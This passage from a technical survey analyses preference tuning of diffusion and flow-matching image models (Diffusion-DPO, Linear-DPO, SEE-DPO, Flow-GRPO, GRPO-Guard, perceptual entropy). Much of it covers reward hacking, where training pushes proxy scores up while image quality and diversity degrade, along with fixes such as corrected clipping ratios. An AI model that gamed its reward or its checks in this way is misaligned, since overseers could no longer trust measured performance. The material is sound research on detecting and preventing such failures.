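DPOP, a version of DPO designed for language models, guards against a drop in the preferred answer's probability. When Fu and colleagues adapted it to Stable Diffusion 1.5, it reached an ImageReward score of 0.374, compared with 0.171 for Diffusion-DPO. This improvement supports the view that language and diffusion models share a cause for outputs getting worse as the margin grows. The problem is therefore probably not specific to diffusion models, though the surrogate could still make it more severe.

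### What the bound could add

Lowering a rejected image's ELBO can widen the gap between the ELBO and the true log-likelihood without making the image less likely. This would not improve the margin if the loss used the exact likelihood. The ELBO therefore gives the model another way to reduce the loss without learning the preference, and the model's denoising may get worse as a result.

The noised images may also differ from the states the model passes through during generation. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Inversion-DPO*, argue that using noised images in place of those states causes large estimation errors. They instead reconstruct a path by running a deterministic sampler backward from the image to noise, and report that training converges more than twice as fast. Their path is still approximate, because the method assumes that the predicted noise barely changes between neighboring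 steps. The method also reduces the number of terms in the loss, so the faster convergence does not by itself show that errors in Diffusion-DPO's estimates were slowing training.

Researchers could probably test this directly by computing the ODE likelihood for a few hundred image pairs at several checkpoints, although it takes too much compute to use in training. If the likelihoods of the preferred images fell along with their ELBOs, the failure would closely match the one in language models. If only the ELBOs fell, the surrogate would be the more likely cause.

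### Unequal signals across noise levels

Moving the average outside ℓ also means that the model must separate the two images at each noise level, whereas exact DPO only requires enough total separation across all levels. Kang and colleagues measured the implicit reward in ten intervals of the noise schedule, using 500 image pairs for each. It was much smaller at the high noise levels where sampling begins, so the preference signal is weak in the steps that determine the layout.

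They also tested whether the implicit reward ranks images correctly. On 5,000 held-out pairs, the released Diffusion-DPO model gave the preferred image a higher implicit reward only 48.3% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Yet in their own Diffusion-DPO run, the tuned model's images beat those of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on PickScore about 80% of the time. The model evidently improved without learning to tell preferred from rejected images as DPO's derivation assumes. Part of the poor accuracy could come from noise, since the reward at a single step is a rough estimate of the full difference in ELBOs.

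Their remedy trains more often on high noise levels, gives the implicit reward more weight there, and updates the reference model during training until that model has moved too far from the original. The table shows the average win rate against untuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on five automatic scorers.

| Method | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | 69.4% |
| With more training at high noise | 67.8% |
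| With an updated reference model | 76.8% |
| With an updated reference and more training at high noise | 77.0% |
| With all three changes | 78.8% |

The full method also raised the ranking accuracy to 60.1%. Most of the improvement in win rate came from updating the reference model. The two changes for noise levels together added only about two points, so the imbalance is real but probably not the main weakness of Diffusion-DPO. Training was much more sensitive to the learning rate. Raising it from 1 × 10⁻⁸ to 5 × 10⁻⁸ reduced the average win rate to 24.4%.

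### Linear-DPO and the choice of data

*Linear-DPO* traces this sensitivity to the size of the multiplier βn wₜ. The gradient of the Diffusion-DPO loss is

∇L = E[βn wₜ · s · (∇e(x⁺) − ∇e(x⁻))], where s = 1/(1 + e^m)

The factor s is 0.5 at the start and shrinks as the margin m grows. With a typical multiplier of 2,500, an error difference of 0.001 gives a margin of 2.5 and reduces s to 0.08. The updates are therefore very large at first and nearly vanish once the model separates a pair. Li and colleagues argue that image generators need small, sustained updates to refine details.

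Their method removes the multiplier on the gradient and replaces s with the linear weight 0.5 − 0.2m, restricted to values between 0.01 and 1. The reference model follows a moving average of the tuned model. These changes allow a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, similar to the rate used in supervised fine-tuning.

On the Pick-a-Pic test prompts, the ImageReward score of Stable Diffusion 1.5 rose from 0.101 to 0.307 with Diffusion-DPO, 0.635 with supervised fine-tuning, and 0.810 with Linear-DPO. Linear-DPO's advantage over Diffusion-DPO was less consistent on SDXL, where their scores on HPSv3, a newer preference model, were almost identical at 7.162 and 7.157.

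These results suggest that the rejected image's gradient is not the whole problem. Linear-DPO does not weaken that gradient relative to the preferred image's, and continues to apply it after the pair is separated. It may succeed because it also limits the overall size of the updates. Li and colleagues do find that setting the minimum weight too high causes over-optimization. Their training curves show how often the implicit reward ranks a pair correctly, but not whether the preferred image's error rises.

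The choice of data made a clearer difference. Untuned Stable Diffusion 3 Medium scored 12.18 on HPSv3 with the HPDv2 test prompts. Diffusion-DPO lowered the score to 11.59 when the training pairs came from Pick-a-Pic, which contains many images from older, weaker generators. With pairs from newer generators and real photographs, the score rose to 12.84 or 13.27 (the paper reports both). Linear-DPO trained on Pick-a-Pic also scored below the untuned model, at 11.84. The surrogate was the same in each comparison, so the data caused the drop. An exact likelihood would probably not have prevented it, because people's choices between two weak images contain little information about how to improve a stronger model.

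### When the KL term is not enough

The parameter β in DPO represents the strength of a KL penalty, but Shekhar and colleagues find that this penalty reduces reward hacking in diffusion models without eliminating it. They suspect that the reference model's images are already too similar, so staying close to it preserves a lack of variety. Their method, SEE-DPO, adds a bonus for entropy, with strength γ relative to the KL penalty. The new optimum is

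p(x) ∝ p_ref(x)^(1/(1+γ)) · exp(r(x)/(β(1 + γ)))

The first factor flattens the reference distribution, and the second weakens the influence of the reward, as a larger β would. In the toy case with three images, β = 0.1 puts 99.99% of the probability on the third image. Adding the bonus with γ = 3 reduces this to 91%, but raising β to 0.4 instead reduces it to 88%. In this example, the gain in variety comes from the larger effective β, and flattening the reference slightly reduces that gain.

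The clearest reward hacking in Shekhar and colleagues' experiments occurred with D3PO, which applies DPO to the exact probabilities of denoising steps. The model generated new images during training, and PickScore ratings determined which were preferred. The reward first dropped, then climbed quickly as the images became noisy and repetitive. Shekhar and colleagues did not see this pattern with Diffusion-DPO, although they describe that method in their abstract as highly susceptible to reward hacking. They suggest that Diffusion-DPO's much larger dataset of human choices protected it.

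They also generated ten images per prompt and measured the pixel differences from a base image. The average difference was 0.375 for untuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, 0.374 for Diffusion-DPO and 0.246 for D3PO. The entropy bonus raised the average to 0.430 for Diffusion-DPO and 0.305 for D3PO. Pixel differences are a crude measure of variety, but ten human raters also found the images from SEE-DPO more diverse.

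D3PO and Diffusion-DPO differ in both their surrogates and their data, so this comparison does not isolate either cause. But D3PO could learn to produce images that PickScore overrates, while Diffusion-DPO trained only on fixed images that people had judged. This suggests that the scorer caused the hacking, and that a KL term could delay the hacking without correcting the scorer's errors. A later section examines KL penalties in online training, where a reward function scores new images as the model generates them.

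## Flow-GRPO: clipping that rarely restrains rewarded samples

*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, May 2025) brought online training to flow-matching models. The model keeps generating new images during training and a reward function scores them, whereas Diffusion-DPO learns from a fixed set of images. Clipping the policy ratio is supposed to keep each update small. Five months later, *GRPO-Guard* reported that the upper limit on the ratio never took effect for images with above-average rewards, and that the images deteriorated while the proxy reward rose.

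### Adding noise to a deterministic sampler

A flow-matching model mixes an image x₀ with noise ε along a straight line, xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + tε, where t runs from 0 for the image to 1 for pure noise. The network predicts the velocity, v = ε − x₀. To generate an image, an ODE sampler starts at t = 1 and repeatedly takes a short step of length Δt against the predicted velocity v̂:

x_next = xₜ − v̂ Δt

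An ODE step has no usable density, and the sampler never tries alternatives that a reward could compare. Flow-GRPO therefore adds fresh Gaussian noise z at each step and removes some of the noise already present so that, ideally, the distribution of images does not change:

x_next = xₜ − [v̂ + (gₜ²/2t) ε̂] Δt + gₜ√Δt · z, where ε̂ = xₜ + (1 − t)v̂

Here ε̂ is the noise implied by the predicted velocity, and gₜ sets the amount of fresh noise. Flow-GRPO uses gₜ = a√(t/(1 − t)) with a constant a, so it adds more noise in early steps than in late ones. Each step is now a Gaussian with a known center mₜ and width σₜ = gₜ√Δt, as in DDPO.

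### Group-relative advantages and clipping

Liu and colleagues generate 24 images per prompt, using only 10 steps for each. As in the GRPO runs on Janus-Pro, each image's advantage A is the number of standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's mean. If 6 of the 24 images earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the successful images get an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences. A group split evenly between rewards of 0.80 and 0.81 gets advantages of −1 and 1, the same as a group split evenly between 0 and 1.

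The clipped objective is also the same, except that ρ is now the policy ratio of one denoising step instead of one token. Let δ be the clip range. For rewarded samples (A > 0), the update pushes ρ up, and only the upper limit restrains it, by removing the gradient once ρ exceeds 1 + δ. For penalized samples (A < 0), the update pushes ρ down, and only the lower limit restrains it, by removing the gradient once ρ falls below 1 − δ. Neither limit affects the first update after sampling, because the current model is still the one that produced the images, so ρ is 1. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) notes that if every update uses fresh samples, ρ is always 1 and the clip range makes no difference.

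*DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which appeared in the same month, uses nearly the same objective for diffusion and flow-matching models, and for video as well as images. Its sampler adds noise at a constant rate, and it trains on a random 60% of the steps. It omits the KL penalty by default because the penalty made little difference in the paper's tests. All images for a prompt start from the same noise. When the starting noise differed, training on video became unstable and led to reward hacking.

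For several rewards, DanceGRPO computes an advantage from each and adds them up. Training FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2.1 alone raised that score from 0.304 to 0.372, but the CLIP score fell from 0.405 to 0.376, GenEval fell from 0.659 to 0.561, and the images looked unnaturally "oily". With CLIP as a second reward, HPSv2.1 was 0.343, CLIP was 0.427 and GenEval was 0.687. Xue and colleagues also tried a DDPO-style objective on flow-matching models, but it always diverged, which is training collapse rather than reward hacking.

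Both methods spread quickly. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, count more than 200 papers in the line of work that followed Flow-GRPO.

### Why most ratios fall below 1

*GRPO-Guard* traces the failure of clipping to the formula for the policy ratio. The old model produced a step x_next = m_old + σz, and later updates have moved the center to m_new. Writing Δ for the shift m_new − m_old and subtracting the two log-densities gives

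log ρ = ‖x_next − m_old‖²/(2σ²) − ‖x_next − m_new‖²/(2σ²) = (Δ·z)/σ − ‖Δ‖²/(2σ²)

The noise z averages to zero, so the first term on the right does too. The mean log-ratio is therefore −‖Δ‖²/(2σ²), which is negative whenever the center has moved. Most ratios are below 1, so rewarded samples seldom reach the upper limit, while penalized samples reach the lower limit more easily.

The paper logged how often ratios crossed the clipping limits during training with Flow-GRPO. No ratios exceeded the upper limit at any denoising step. Many fell below the lower limit, but only at the last step.

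The noise schedule explains the concentration at the end. The size of the shift matters only relative to the noise, so let d = ‖Δ‖/σ. With Flow-GRPO's choice of gₜ and equal step lengths, the same change in predicted velocity produces a d nine times larger at t = 0.1 than at t = 0.9. At most steps, then, clipping restrained neither kind of sample, and it was one-sided only at the end. But the tuned model also behaved strangely before the last step. Its early steps settled on bare layouts with only the main subjects, and its late steps left noise and artifacts.

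### The negative mean is not peculiar to Gaussians

*GRPO-Guard* calls the negative bias "a key distinction from LLMs", because language models use token probabilities instead of Gaussian densities. Ping, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-DPPO*, likewise describe it as intrinsic to Gaussian policies. But the mean log-ratio is negative for any policy that has changed. For samples from the old model,

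E[log ρ] = −KL(p_old ‖ p_new) and E[ρ] = Σ p_old · (p_new/p_old) = Σ p_new = 1

The expression ‖Δ‖²/(2σ²) is the KL divergence between two Gaussians of equal variance. A language model that chooses between two words shows the same pattern. If training changes their probabilities from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.4, the ratios are 1.2 and 0.8, which have a mean of 1 but a mean logarithm of −0.02.

The second identity poses a problem for the explanation because *GRPO-Guard* reports a mean ratio below 1, which a true policy ratio can have only through sampling error. *λ-Controlled GRPO* (Wang, Priye and colleagues, 2026) derives the ratio's full distribution for a Gaussian step. The log-ratio is normal with mean −d²/2 and variance d², so the ratio has median e^(−d²/2) but mean exactly 1. A few large ratios balance the many small ones, and those large ratios should hit the upper clipping limit.

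### An average over 65,536 values

The discrepancy comes from how the code computes the log-density. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-M), the main model in these experiments, denoises a compressed version of the image called a latent. For a 512-by-512 image, the latent holds 16 × 64 × 64 = 65,536 numbers. The log-density of a step is the sum of 65,536 terms, one for each number, but common implementations average the terms instead.

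ByteDance's *Source code for verl_omni.pipelines.schedulers.flow_match_sde* (2026), which adapts a file from Flow-GRPO's own code, averages over every dimension except the batch, and does the same for DanceGRPO's sampler. Wang and colleagues also state that practical Flow-GRPO code stores the average. The measurements in *GRPO-Guard* imply averaging too, although its formulas do not include it. The measured ratios stayed within about 0.001 of 1, and true ratios with so little spread would cross the two limits almost equally often.

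Dividing the log-ratio by the number of values D turns the ratio into its D-th root, ρ^(1/D). *Optimizing Stochastic Policy Geometry for Few-Step Flow Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this "a scaled surrogate, not generally the density ratio" and derives its mean:

E[ρ^(1/D)] = exp(−d²/(2D) + d²/(2D²))

When D is above 1, this mean is below 1 whenever the center has moved. The measurement in *GRPO-Guard* is therefore correct for the quantity in the code, though it would be wrong for the policy ratio.

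Averaging also makes the clip range much looser than its value suggests. *GRPO-Guard* used δ = 0.0001 for Flow-GRPO, far below the 0.2 that *SGA-Flow-GRPO* (2026) gives as common in GRPO, but an averaged ratio of 1.0001 corresponds to a true ratio of 1.0001^65,536, or about 700. Since true ratios are never negative and average 1, at most one sample in 700 can exceed that limit, whether or not the policy is Gaussian. There is no similar bound on how many can fall below 1/700.

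For a Gaussian step, the upper limit is even harder to reach. Let u be the component of the noise z in the direction of the shift, which is a standard normal variable. The averaged log-ratio is (du − d²/2)/D, and it exceeds the upper limit when

u > Dδ/d + d/2

After a small update, the ratio barely responds to the noise, so the first term is large. After a large update, the mean has dropped so far that the second term is large. The sum is smallest at d = √(2Dδ), where it also equals √(2Dδ):

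√(2 × 65,536 × 0.0001) ≈ 3.62

A sample therefore needs noise at least 3.6 standard deviations out to cross the upper limit, whatever the size of the update. That happens for at most about one sample in 6,800. The lower limit behaves quite differently:

| Shift d, in units of the step's noise | Noise needed to cross the upper limit | Share above the upper limit | Share below the lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
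| 1 | 7.1 standard deviations | under 0.0001% | under 0.0001% |
| 2 | 4.3 | 0.001% | 1.1% |
| 3.6 | 3.6 | 0.015% | 50% |
| 5 | 3.8 | 0.007% | 88% |
| 10 | 5.7 | under 0.0001% | over 99.99% |

Once an update is large enough, nearly all penalized samples drop out of training, while nearly all rewarded ones continue to push the model.

The calculation treats the shift as independent of the noise, which is not quite true, because the model has trained on these samples and its center should have moved toward the rewarded ones. The measured share of zero suggests that this effect is too small to matter, as does a test by Wang and colleagues on a tiny version of Stable Diffusion 3. At its last denoising step, the mean averaged log-ratio was −0.0027, as the formula predicted. This is about three measured standard deviations below zero, so hardly any ratio could have been above 1.

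Restoring the sum would not work either. With the true ratio and a clip range of 0.0001, a shift of only d = 0.1 would put 48% of samples above the upper limit and 52% below the lower one, leaving almost none within the range. True ratios also become extreme in so many dimensions. An averaged ratio of 0.999 corresponds to a true ratio of about 3 × 10⁻²⁹. Averaging avoids such numbers, but the result no longer corrects for the samples having come from an older version of the model. As *GRPO-Guard* notes, averaged ratios this close to 1 have a negligible direct effect on the gradient. They mainly determine which samples are clipped.

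The exact density of each step was available, so the intractable image likelihood did not make this choice necessary. Training a language model would produce the same one-sided clipping if its developers averaged log-probabilities over a very long text and used a similarly narrow clip range.

### Restoring the upper limit

*GRPO-Guard* corrects the log-ratio in two ways. It adds back the mean and multiplies the result by the width of the step:

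log ρ_norm = σ(log ρ + ‖Δ‖²/(2σ²)) = Δ·z

The new quantity is symmetric around zero, so rewarded and penalized samples are equally likely to reach their limits. Multiplying by σ makes its spread more similar across steps. The method also divides each step's loss by Δt, because gradient sizes in Flow-GRPO differed by a factor of about 20 between steps. Together, the changes reduced this factor to about 2.5. In the training logs, the shares of ratios above and below the limits became roughly equal.

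*GRPO-Guard* tested the correction on SD3.5-M with Flow-GRPO and on FLUX.1-dev with DanceGRPO, without a KL penalty. The proxy reward was GenEval, PickScore or a score for how accurately the image shows the requested words. The gold score is the average of HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, each divided by the untuned model's score, so the untuned model scores 1.00.

| Model and training reward | Proxy, untuned | Proxy, standard method | Proxy, corrected | Gold, standard method | Gold, corrected |
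|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M, GenEval | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| SD3.5-M, text rendering | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| SD3.5-M, PickScore | 21.5 | 23.1 | 23.3 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| FLUX.1-dev, GenEval | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| FLUX.1-dev, text rendering | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

The standard runs on GenEval and text rendering fit the definition of reward hacking, since the proxy rose and the gold score fell. During text-rendering training, the lettering gradually filled almost the whole picture. GenEval, which was not the reward in that run, fell from 0.63 to 0.52 on SD3.5-M.

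The correction helped in all five comparisons, and the proxy rewards were close enough that slower learning cannot explain the difference. The correction removed almost all of the loss in gold score for text rendering on SD3.5-M, but only about a third of the loss for GenEval. The paper attributes the remaining hacking to the reward model. GenEval's rules don't measure visual quality, so a bare or ugly picture can still get full marks whether or not clipping works.

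### How much clipping explains

The corrected runs also used a lower learning rate, 0.0001 instead of 0.0003 on SD3.5-M and 0.0002 on FLUX.1-dev. Their clip range was much narrower, usually 0.000002, to suit the rescaled ratio. The lower learning rate alone could reduce the damage at the same proxy reward, and the main results do not separate its effect from that of clipping.

In an ablation on text rendering, correcting only the mean substantially reduced the fall in the gold score. Rescaling the ratio reduced it further, although the proxy rose a little more slowly because more rewarded samples were clipped. The paper plots training curves for these variants but doesn't tabulate their scores. Another variant kept the original ratio but reweighted the steps as in TempFlow-GRPO, a method designed for faster learning. Its proxy score rose faster, and its gold score began to fall much earlier.

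Even the first of these changes, adding back the mean, alters the gradient as well as the clipping. It cancels a term in the gradient of the original log-ratio that pulls the new center back toward the old one for rewarded samples and pushes it further away for penalized samples. A cleaner test would keep the original gradient and use the corrected ratio only to decide which samples to clip.

The correction did not keep training stable in every setting either. When Wang and colleagues trained SD3.5-M on PickScore with the normalized ratio, the score on validation prompts fell from 0.8325 at step 40 to 0.8126 at step 80. The training reward also fell, so this looks like the start of training collapse, not reward hacking. They used a single GPU and smaller groups of images, which probably made the updates noisier.

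Their own method also centers the averaged log-ratio, but computes its mean and variance from the Gaussian formula and gives less weight to steps where the model has moved too far. It reached 0.8358 on separate test prompts, compared with 0.8283 for the best checkpoint with the normalized ratio. On FLUX.1-dev, however, standard Flow-GRPO clipped 96% of ratios during PickScore training. The new method clipped 9%, yet the final PickScores were almost identical, at 0.8430 and 0.8429. These experiments have no gold score for overall image quality, so they cannot show whether quality fell equally under both methods. A later section covers further evidence that clipping may be unnecessary.

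Ping and colleagues argue that normalizing the ratio doesn't fix the underlying problem, which is that a single sample's ratio is a noisy measure of how far the model has moved. The exact KL divergence of a step, ‖Δ‖²/(2σ²), needs only the two centers, which training already computes. Their method blocks an update when this divergence exceeds a threshold and the update would move the model further from the old one. Some one-sidedness could remain, because the method still determines the update's direction partly from the ratio, and only 31% of ratios are above 1 even at d = 1.

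One-sided clipping cannot be the only cause of the artifacts that appear when flow models train on preference scores, because similar artifacts appear without Flow-GRPO's ratios. *NORMGUARD* (Pan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tuned SD3.5-M on PickScore with three other methods, including a version of DPO. All three produced sharpened edges, excessive contrast and unnatural color, and lengthened the predicted velocity by 5 to 15%. Scaling the velocity up by a small fraction raises the average squared size of the latent by about twice that fraction, and the extra variation shows up as contrast. Adding a penalty for exceeding the original model's velocity length improved image quality, as judged by vision-language models, with little loss of reward.

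### Damage that the gold score misses

The gold score in *GRPO-Guard* consists of three reward models, none of which reliably detected malformed objects in tests by Hong and colleagues. In the PickScore run, standard Flow-GRPO produced people with distorted bodies and nearly identical faces across random seeds. The gold score still rose by 16%, so the run does not count as reward hacking when judged by that score. PickScore probably misses some of the same flaws as the preference models in the gold score. All of these models also score one image at a time, so they can't detect repetition across images.

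With the correction, body proportions looked realistic and faces remained varied, but the gold score rose only slightly more, from 1.16 to 1.20. The paper shows selected examples of the visual difference but does not measure how alike the faces were.

Human evaluators also compared 100 pairs of images from the standard and corrected methods for the GenEval and text-rendering tasks. They clearly preferred the corrected method for image quality and overall. The comparison left out the PickScore models, where the automatic scores had missed the most obvious damage. It also left out the untuned models, so it did not test whether people would have preferred the images from before training.

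## Flow-GRPO: diversity lost while measured entropy stays constant

Scorers that rate one image at a time did not detect that the faces in *GRPO-Guard*'s PickScore run were nearly identical. Developers of language models often track entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability, to catch a loss of variety early. *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual version of this measure stays constant in Flow-GRPO, however similar the images become.

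### Entropy in language models

At each position in a text, a language model assigns a probability p(v) to every possible next token v. The entropy of that choice is

H = −Σᵥ p(v) log p(v)

Entropy is zero when one token has probability 1, and log 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), when two tokens each have probability 1/2. Only one sequence of tokens produces each text, so summing the token entropies along each generated text and averaging over texts gives the exact entropy of the model's distribution over whole texts.

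Entropy often falls quickly during training. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) covers eleven open models trained without a KL penalty. After 200 updates, about a twelfth of training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gain in performance. The results roughly fit the formula

R = −a e^H + b

where R is validation performance and a and b are positive constants. The formula predicts that performance cannot exceed b − a, the value it reaches when entropy runs out.

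The simplest remedy is to add an entropy bonus to the training objective. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes several others. Clip-Higher raises the upper clipping limit so that unlikely but rewarded tokens keep their gradient. Clip-Cov and KL-Cov restrain updates on tokens that have both high probability and high advantage, because these tokens cause most of the fall in entropy. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) find in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* that clipping penalized samples raises a language model's entropy, while clipping rewarded samples lowers it.

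Low entropy is not always harmful. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports runs in which low entropy reflected productive sharpening, and recommends checking entropy alongside validation results.

### Why the entropy of a denoising step cannot change

For an image generator, the entropy of the finished images is intractable, so the usual measure is the entropy of each denoising step. In Flow-GRPO, a step is x_next = m + σz, where the network's weights determine the center m and the noise schedule sets the width σ. Substituting this into the Gaussian log-density gives

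−log p(x_next | xₜ) = ‖z‖²/2 + (D/2) log(2πσ²)

where D is the number of values in the latent. Since ‖z‖² averages D, the entropy of the step is

H = (D/2)(1 + log(2πσ²))

The formula for H does not include the center m, so tuning can move m anywhere without changing H. The gradient of H with respect to the weights is therefore exactly zero, and an entropy bonus has no effect on training. The entropy of the whole path is the entropy of the starting noise plus the entropies of all the steps, so its gradient is zero as well. The same applies to DDPO, which also uses preset widths.

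An entropy bonus can still disrupt training if the code estimates it from stored samples. After the first update, those samples come from an older model, and the average of −log p over them contains an extra term, ‖Δ‖²/(2σ²), where Δ is the shift in the center since sampling. The bonus then rewards any movement away from the older model. This could explain why, when Tan and colleagues added an entropy bonus to DDPO, a weight of 0.05 did not stop the loss of variety and a weight of 0.10 quickly destabilized training.

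### A collapse that per-step entropy misses

Suppose each image is a single number and the generator has only one denoising step. It draws starting noise x₁ from a standard normal distribution and outputs x₀ = m(x₁) + z. Before tuning, m is +3 if x₁ is positive and −3 if it is negative, so the outputs form two equally common clusters. After tuning, m is always +3. The entropies, in nats, are:

| | Two clusters | One cluster |
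|---|---|---|
| Starting noise | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| Denoising step | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| Whole path | 2.84 | 2.84 |
| Output | 2.11 | 1.42 |
| Starting noise, once the output is known | 0.73 | 1.42 |

The output's entropy falls by about 0.69 nats, or log 2, because one of two equally likely clusters has disappeared. The path's entropy stays the same because the last row rises by the same amount. With two clusters, an output almost always reveals the sign of its starting noise, but with one it reveals nothing about the noise because all starting noises lead to the same kind of output.

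In a language model, this compensation is impossible because the text determines the path. If a model that chose "left" or "right" with equal probability now always chooses "left", the token entropy must fall from 0.69 to zero. A diffusion model's per-step entropy does not reflect the equivalent change because it describes paths instead of images. This failure therefore results from the likelihood surrogate. If the network chose the width of each step's distribution, per-step entropy could vary, but it still would not depend on where those distributions are centered.

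### Measurements on FLUX.1-dev

Tan and colleagues tuned FLUX.1-dev with Flow-GRPO, using PickScore as the reward. During training, per-step entropy and variance in the latent space stayed nearly constant, while variance fell in pixel space and in the reward model's feature space. These declines are the empirical finding, since the constant entropy follows from the algebra.

They then generated 100 images for each of 85 prompts. Tuning reduced the average distance between images in the feature space of DINO, a general-purpose vision network, from 0.70 to 0.54, and the Vendi score from 5.14 to 2.82. All six automatic quality scores rose, so by those measures diversity collapsed without reward hacking.

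On SD3.5-M, they report only GenEval accuracy, not entropy or diversity. When they trained a video model, Wan2.1, with Flow-GRPO, variance fell even with an entropy bonus. *DiverseGRPO* (2025) independently found that a model trained with Flow-GRPO without a KL penalty produced nearly identical facial expressions and viewpoints when asked for photos of a young woman.

### The mode-seeking explanation

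Tan and colleagues attribute the collapse to the policy gradient, which they describe as mode-seeking, meaning that it favors a few peaks of a target distribution over covering them all. They define a target over denoising paths, p_A ∝ p_old exp(A), where A is the advantage, and show that

∇E[A] = ∇[−KL(p ‖ p_A) + KL(p ‖ p_old)]

Both terms are reverse KL divergences, which average over the model's own samples. The forward divergence, KL(p_A ‖ p), averages over the target. Suppose a target splits its probability evenly between two images and the model gives the second only 1%. The reverse divergence is 0.64 and the forward divergence is 1.61. As the model's probability for the second image approaches zero, the reverse divergence levels off at 0.69, while the forward divergence grows without limit. A reverse divergence therefore only weakly penalizes the model for losing a rare kind of image.

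Training maximizes Tan and colleagues' formula, and the second term has a plus sign, so it cancels the pull toward the old model, p_old, that is implicit in the first term. Tan and colleagues instead interpret the second term as a pull toward the old model. The cancellation leaves only the expected advantage, so the formula restates the objective, whose exact optimum already collapses when there is no penalty.

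Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *TMPO*, give a decomposition that makes the pressure clearer. For a target q proportional to exp(r),

E[r] = −KL(p ‖ q) − H(p) + log Z

Maximizing the reward thus favors a small reverse divergence from q and also a low entropy H(p).

GX-Chen and colleagues instead blame the target distribution, which they find tends to be concentrated with either direction of the divergence. A later version of their work, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026), rescales the rewards so that the target covers all high-reward regions. This improved diversity in language models with both directions.

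Whichever account is right, language models face the same pressure to lose diversity. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports that their output diversity declines continuously when they are trained without a KL penalty. An exact likelihood would therefore have revealed the loss of entropy in Flow-GRPO but not removed the incentive behind it.

The intractable likelihood also rules out some remedies for lost diversity. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its probability, so that rare outcomes get a larger reward. Applying this to a diffusion model would require the probability of each generated image, p(x₀), which is intractable.

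### Perceptual entropy

Tan and colleagues propose a replacement that measures spread in the features of a vision network. Let φ(x) be the features obtained by decoding a noisy latent x into pixels and passing the result through PickScore's encoder or DINO. Perceptual entropy treats the features after a denoising step as a Gaussian around φ(m):

H_perc = E[‖φ(x_next) − φ(m)‖²/(2σ²)] + constant

It measures how far the fresh noise moves the features, relative to the size of the noise.

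Perceptual entropy is not a true entropy in feature space, because its formula omits the correction for how φ stretches and squeezes space. Tan and colleagues also assume that φ is smooth enough for φ(m) to be close to the average of φ(x_next). Under the same assumption, perceptual entropy is approximately ‖J‖²/2 plus a constant, where J is the matrix of φ's derivatives at m. It therefore measures how sensitive the features are to small changes within one step, not how much finished images differ from one another. In the toy example with φ(x) = x, it would be the same for one cluster as for two.

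The case for using perceptual entropy as a warning sign thus rests mainly on experiments. On FLUX.1-dev, perceptual entropy fell as the reward rose, along a curve of the same form as the one for language models.

Two remedies use this measure. Perceptual Entropy Constraint (Perc-EC) adds it to each image's reward with weight λ, before the group normalization. Perceptual VAE Constraint (Perc-VC) also subtracts the corresponding term for the latent space. On fresh samples, that term equals ‖z‖²/2 plus a constant, so it creates no incentive on average. It may still reduce noise by correcting for steps that happened to receive large random changes.

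The table shows results on FLUX.1-dev with PickScore as the reward. All versions of perceptual entropy here use PickScore's encoder, so the DINO measures are independent of the bonus.

| Method | PickScore | ImageReward | DINO distance | Vendi score (DINO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 0.226 | 1.089 | 0.70 | 5.14 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.243 | 1.375 | 0.54 | 2.82 |
| With a per-step entropy bonus | 0.240 | 1.362 | 0.53 | 2.74 |
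| With Clip-Cov, using step densities | 0.241 | 1.426 | 0.59 | 3.42 |
| With Perc-VC, λ = 0.03 | 0.246 | 1.489 | 0.61 | 3.61 |
| With Perc-EC, λ = 0.05 | 0.240 | 1.446 | 0.66 | 4.10 |
| With Perc-EC, λ = 0.10 | 0.235 | 1.340 | 0.78 | 6.41 |

The ordinary entropy bonus did not preserve variety. Perc-VC at λ = 0.03 improved on Flow-GRPO in all four columns, while Perc-EC at λ = 0.10 produced more variety than the untuned model but lost some reward. The extra computation added 1 to 3% to the time per iteration. On SD3.5-M, Perc-EC raised GenEval accuracy from 0.95 to 0.97.

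An ablation casts doubt on how much of the benefit comes from perceptual entropy itself. Tan and colleagues replaced it in Perc-EC with ordinary per-step entropy, which adds only random noise to the reward. The DINO distance was still 0.61, so more than half of the improvement over Flow-GRPO remained. Noise in the reward could preserve variety by weakening the optimization. The PickScore for this run would help test that explanation, but they do not report it. Clip-Cov also helped when it used step densities, although on fresh samples these reflect only the noise drawn.

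The perceptual entropy bonus could also encourage images that the encoder misjudges, if the same encoder supplies the reward. The bonus favors images where the encoder responds strongly to small changes, but Kim and Sim suspected that scores are unreliable where the reward is steep, and penalized steep slopes for that reason.

In a small user study, twenty participants made 100 comparisons between sets of images from Perc-EC and Flow-GRPO. They preferred Perc-EC for diversity in 82% of comparisons and overall in 64%, but they preferred Flow-GRPO for quality more often than Perc-EC (43% to 38%). The study did not compare Perc-EC with the untuned model or with simpler ways of weakening the optimization.

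### Uni-TMPO: matching a distribution over samples

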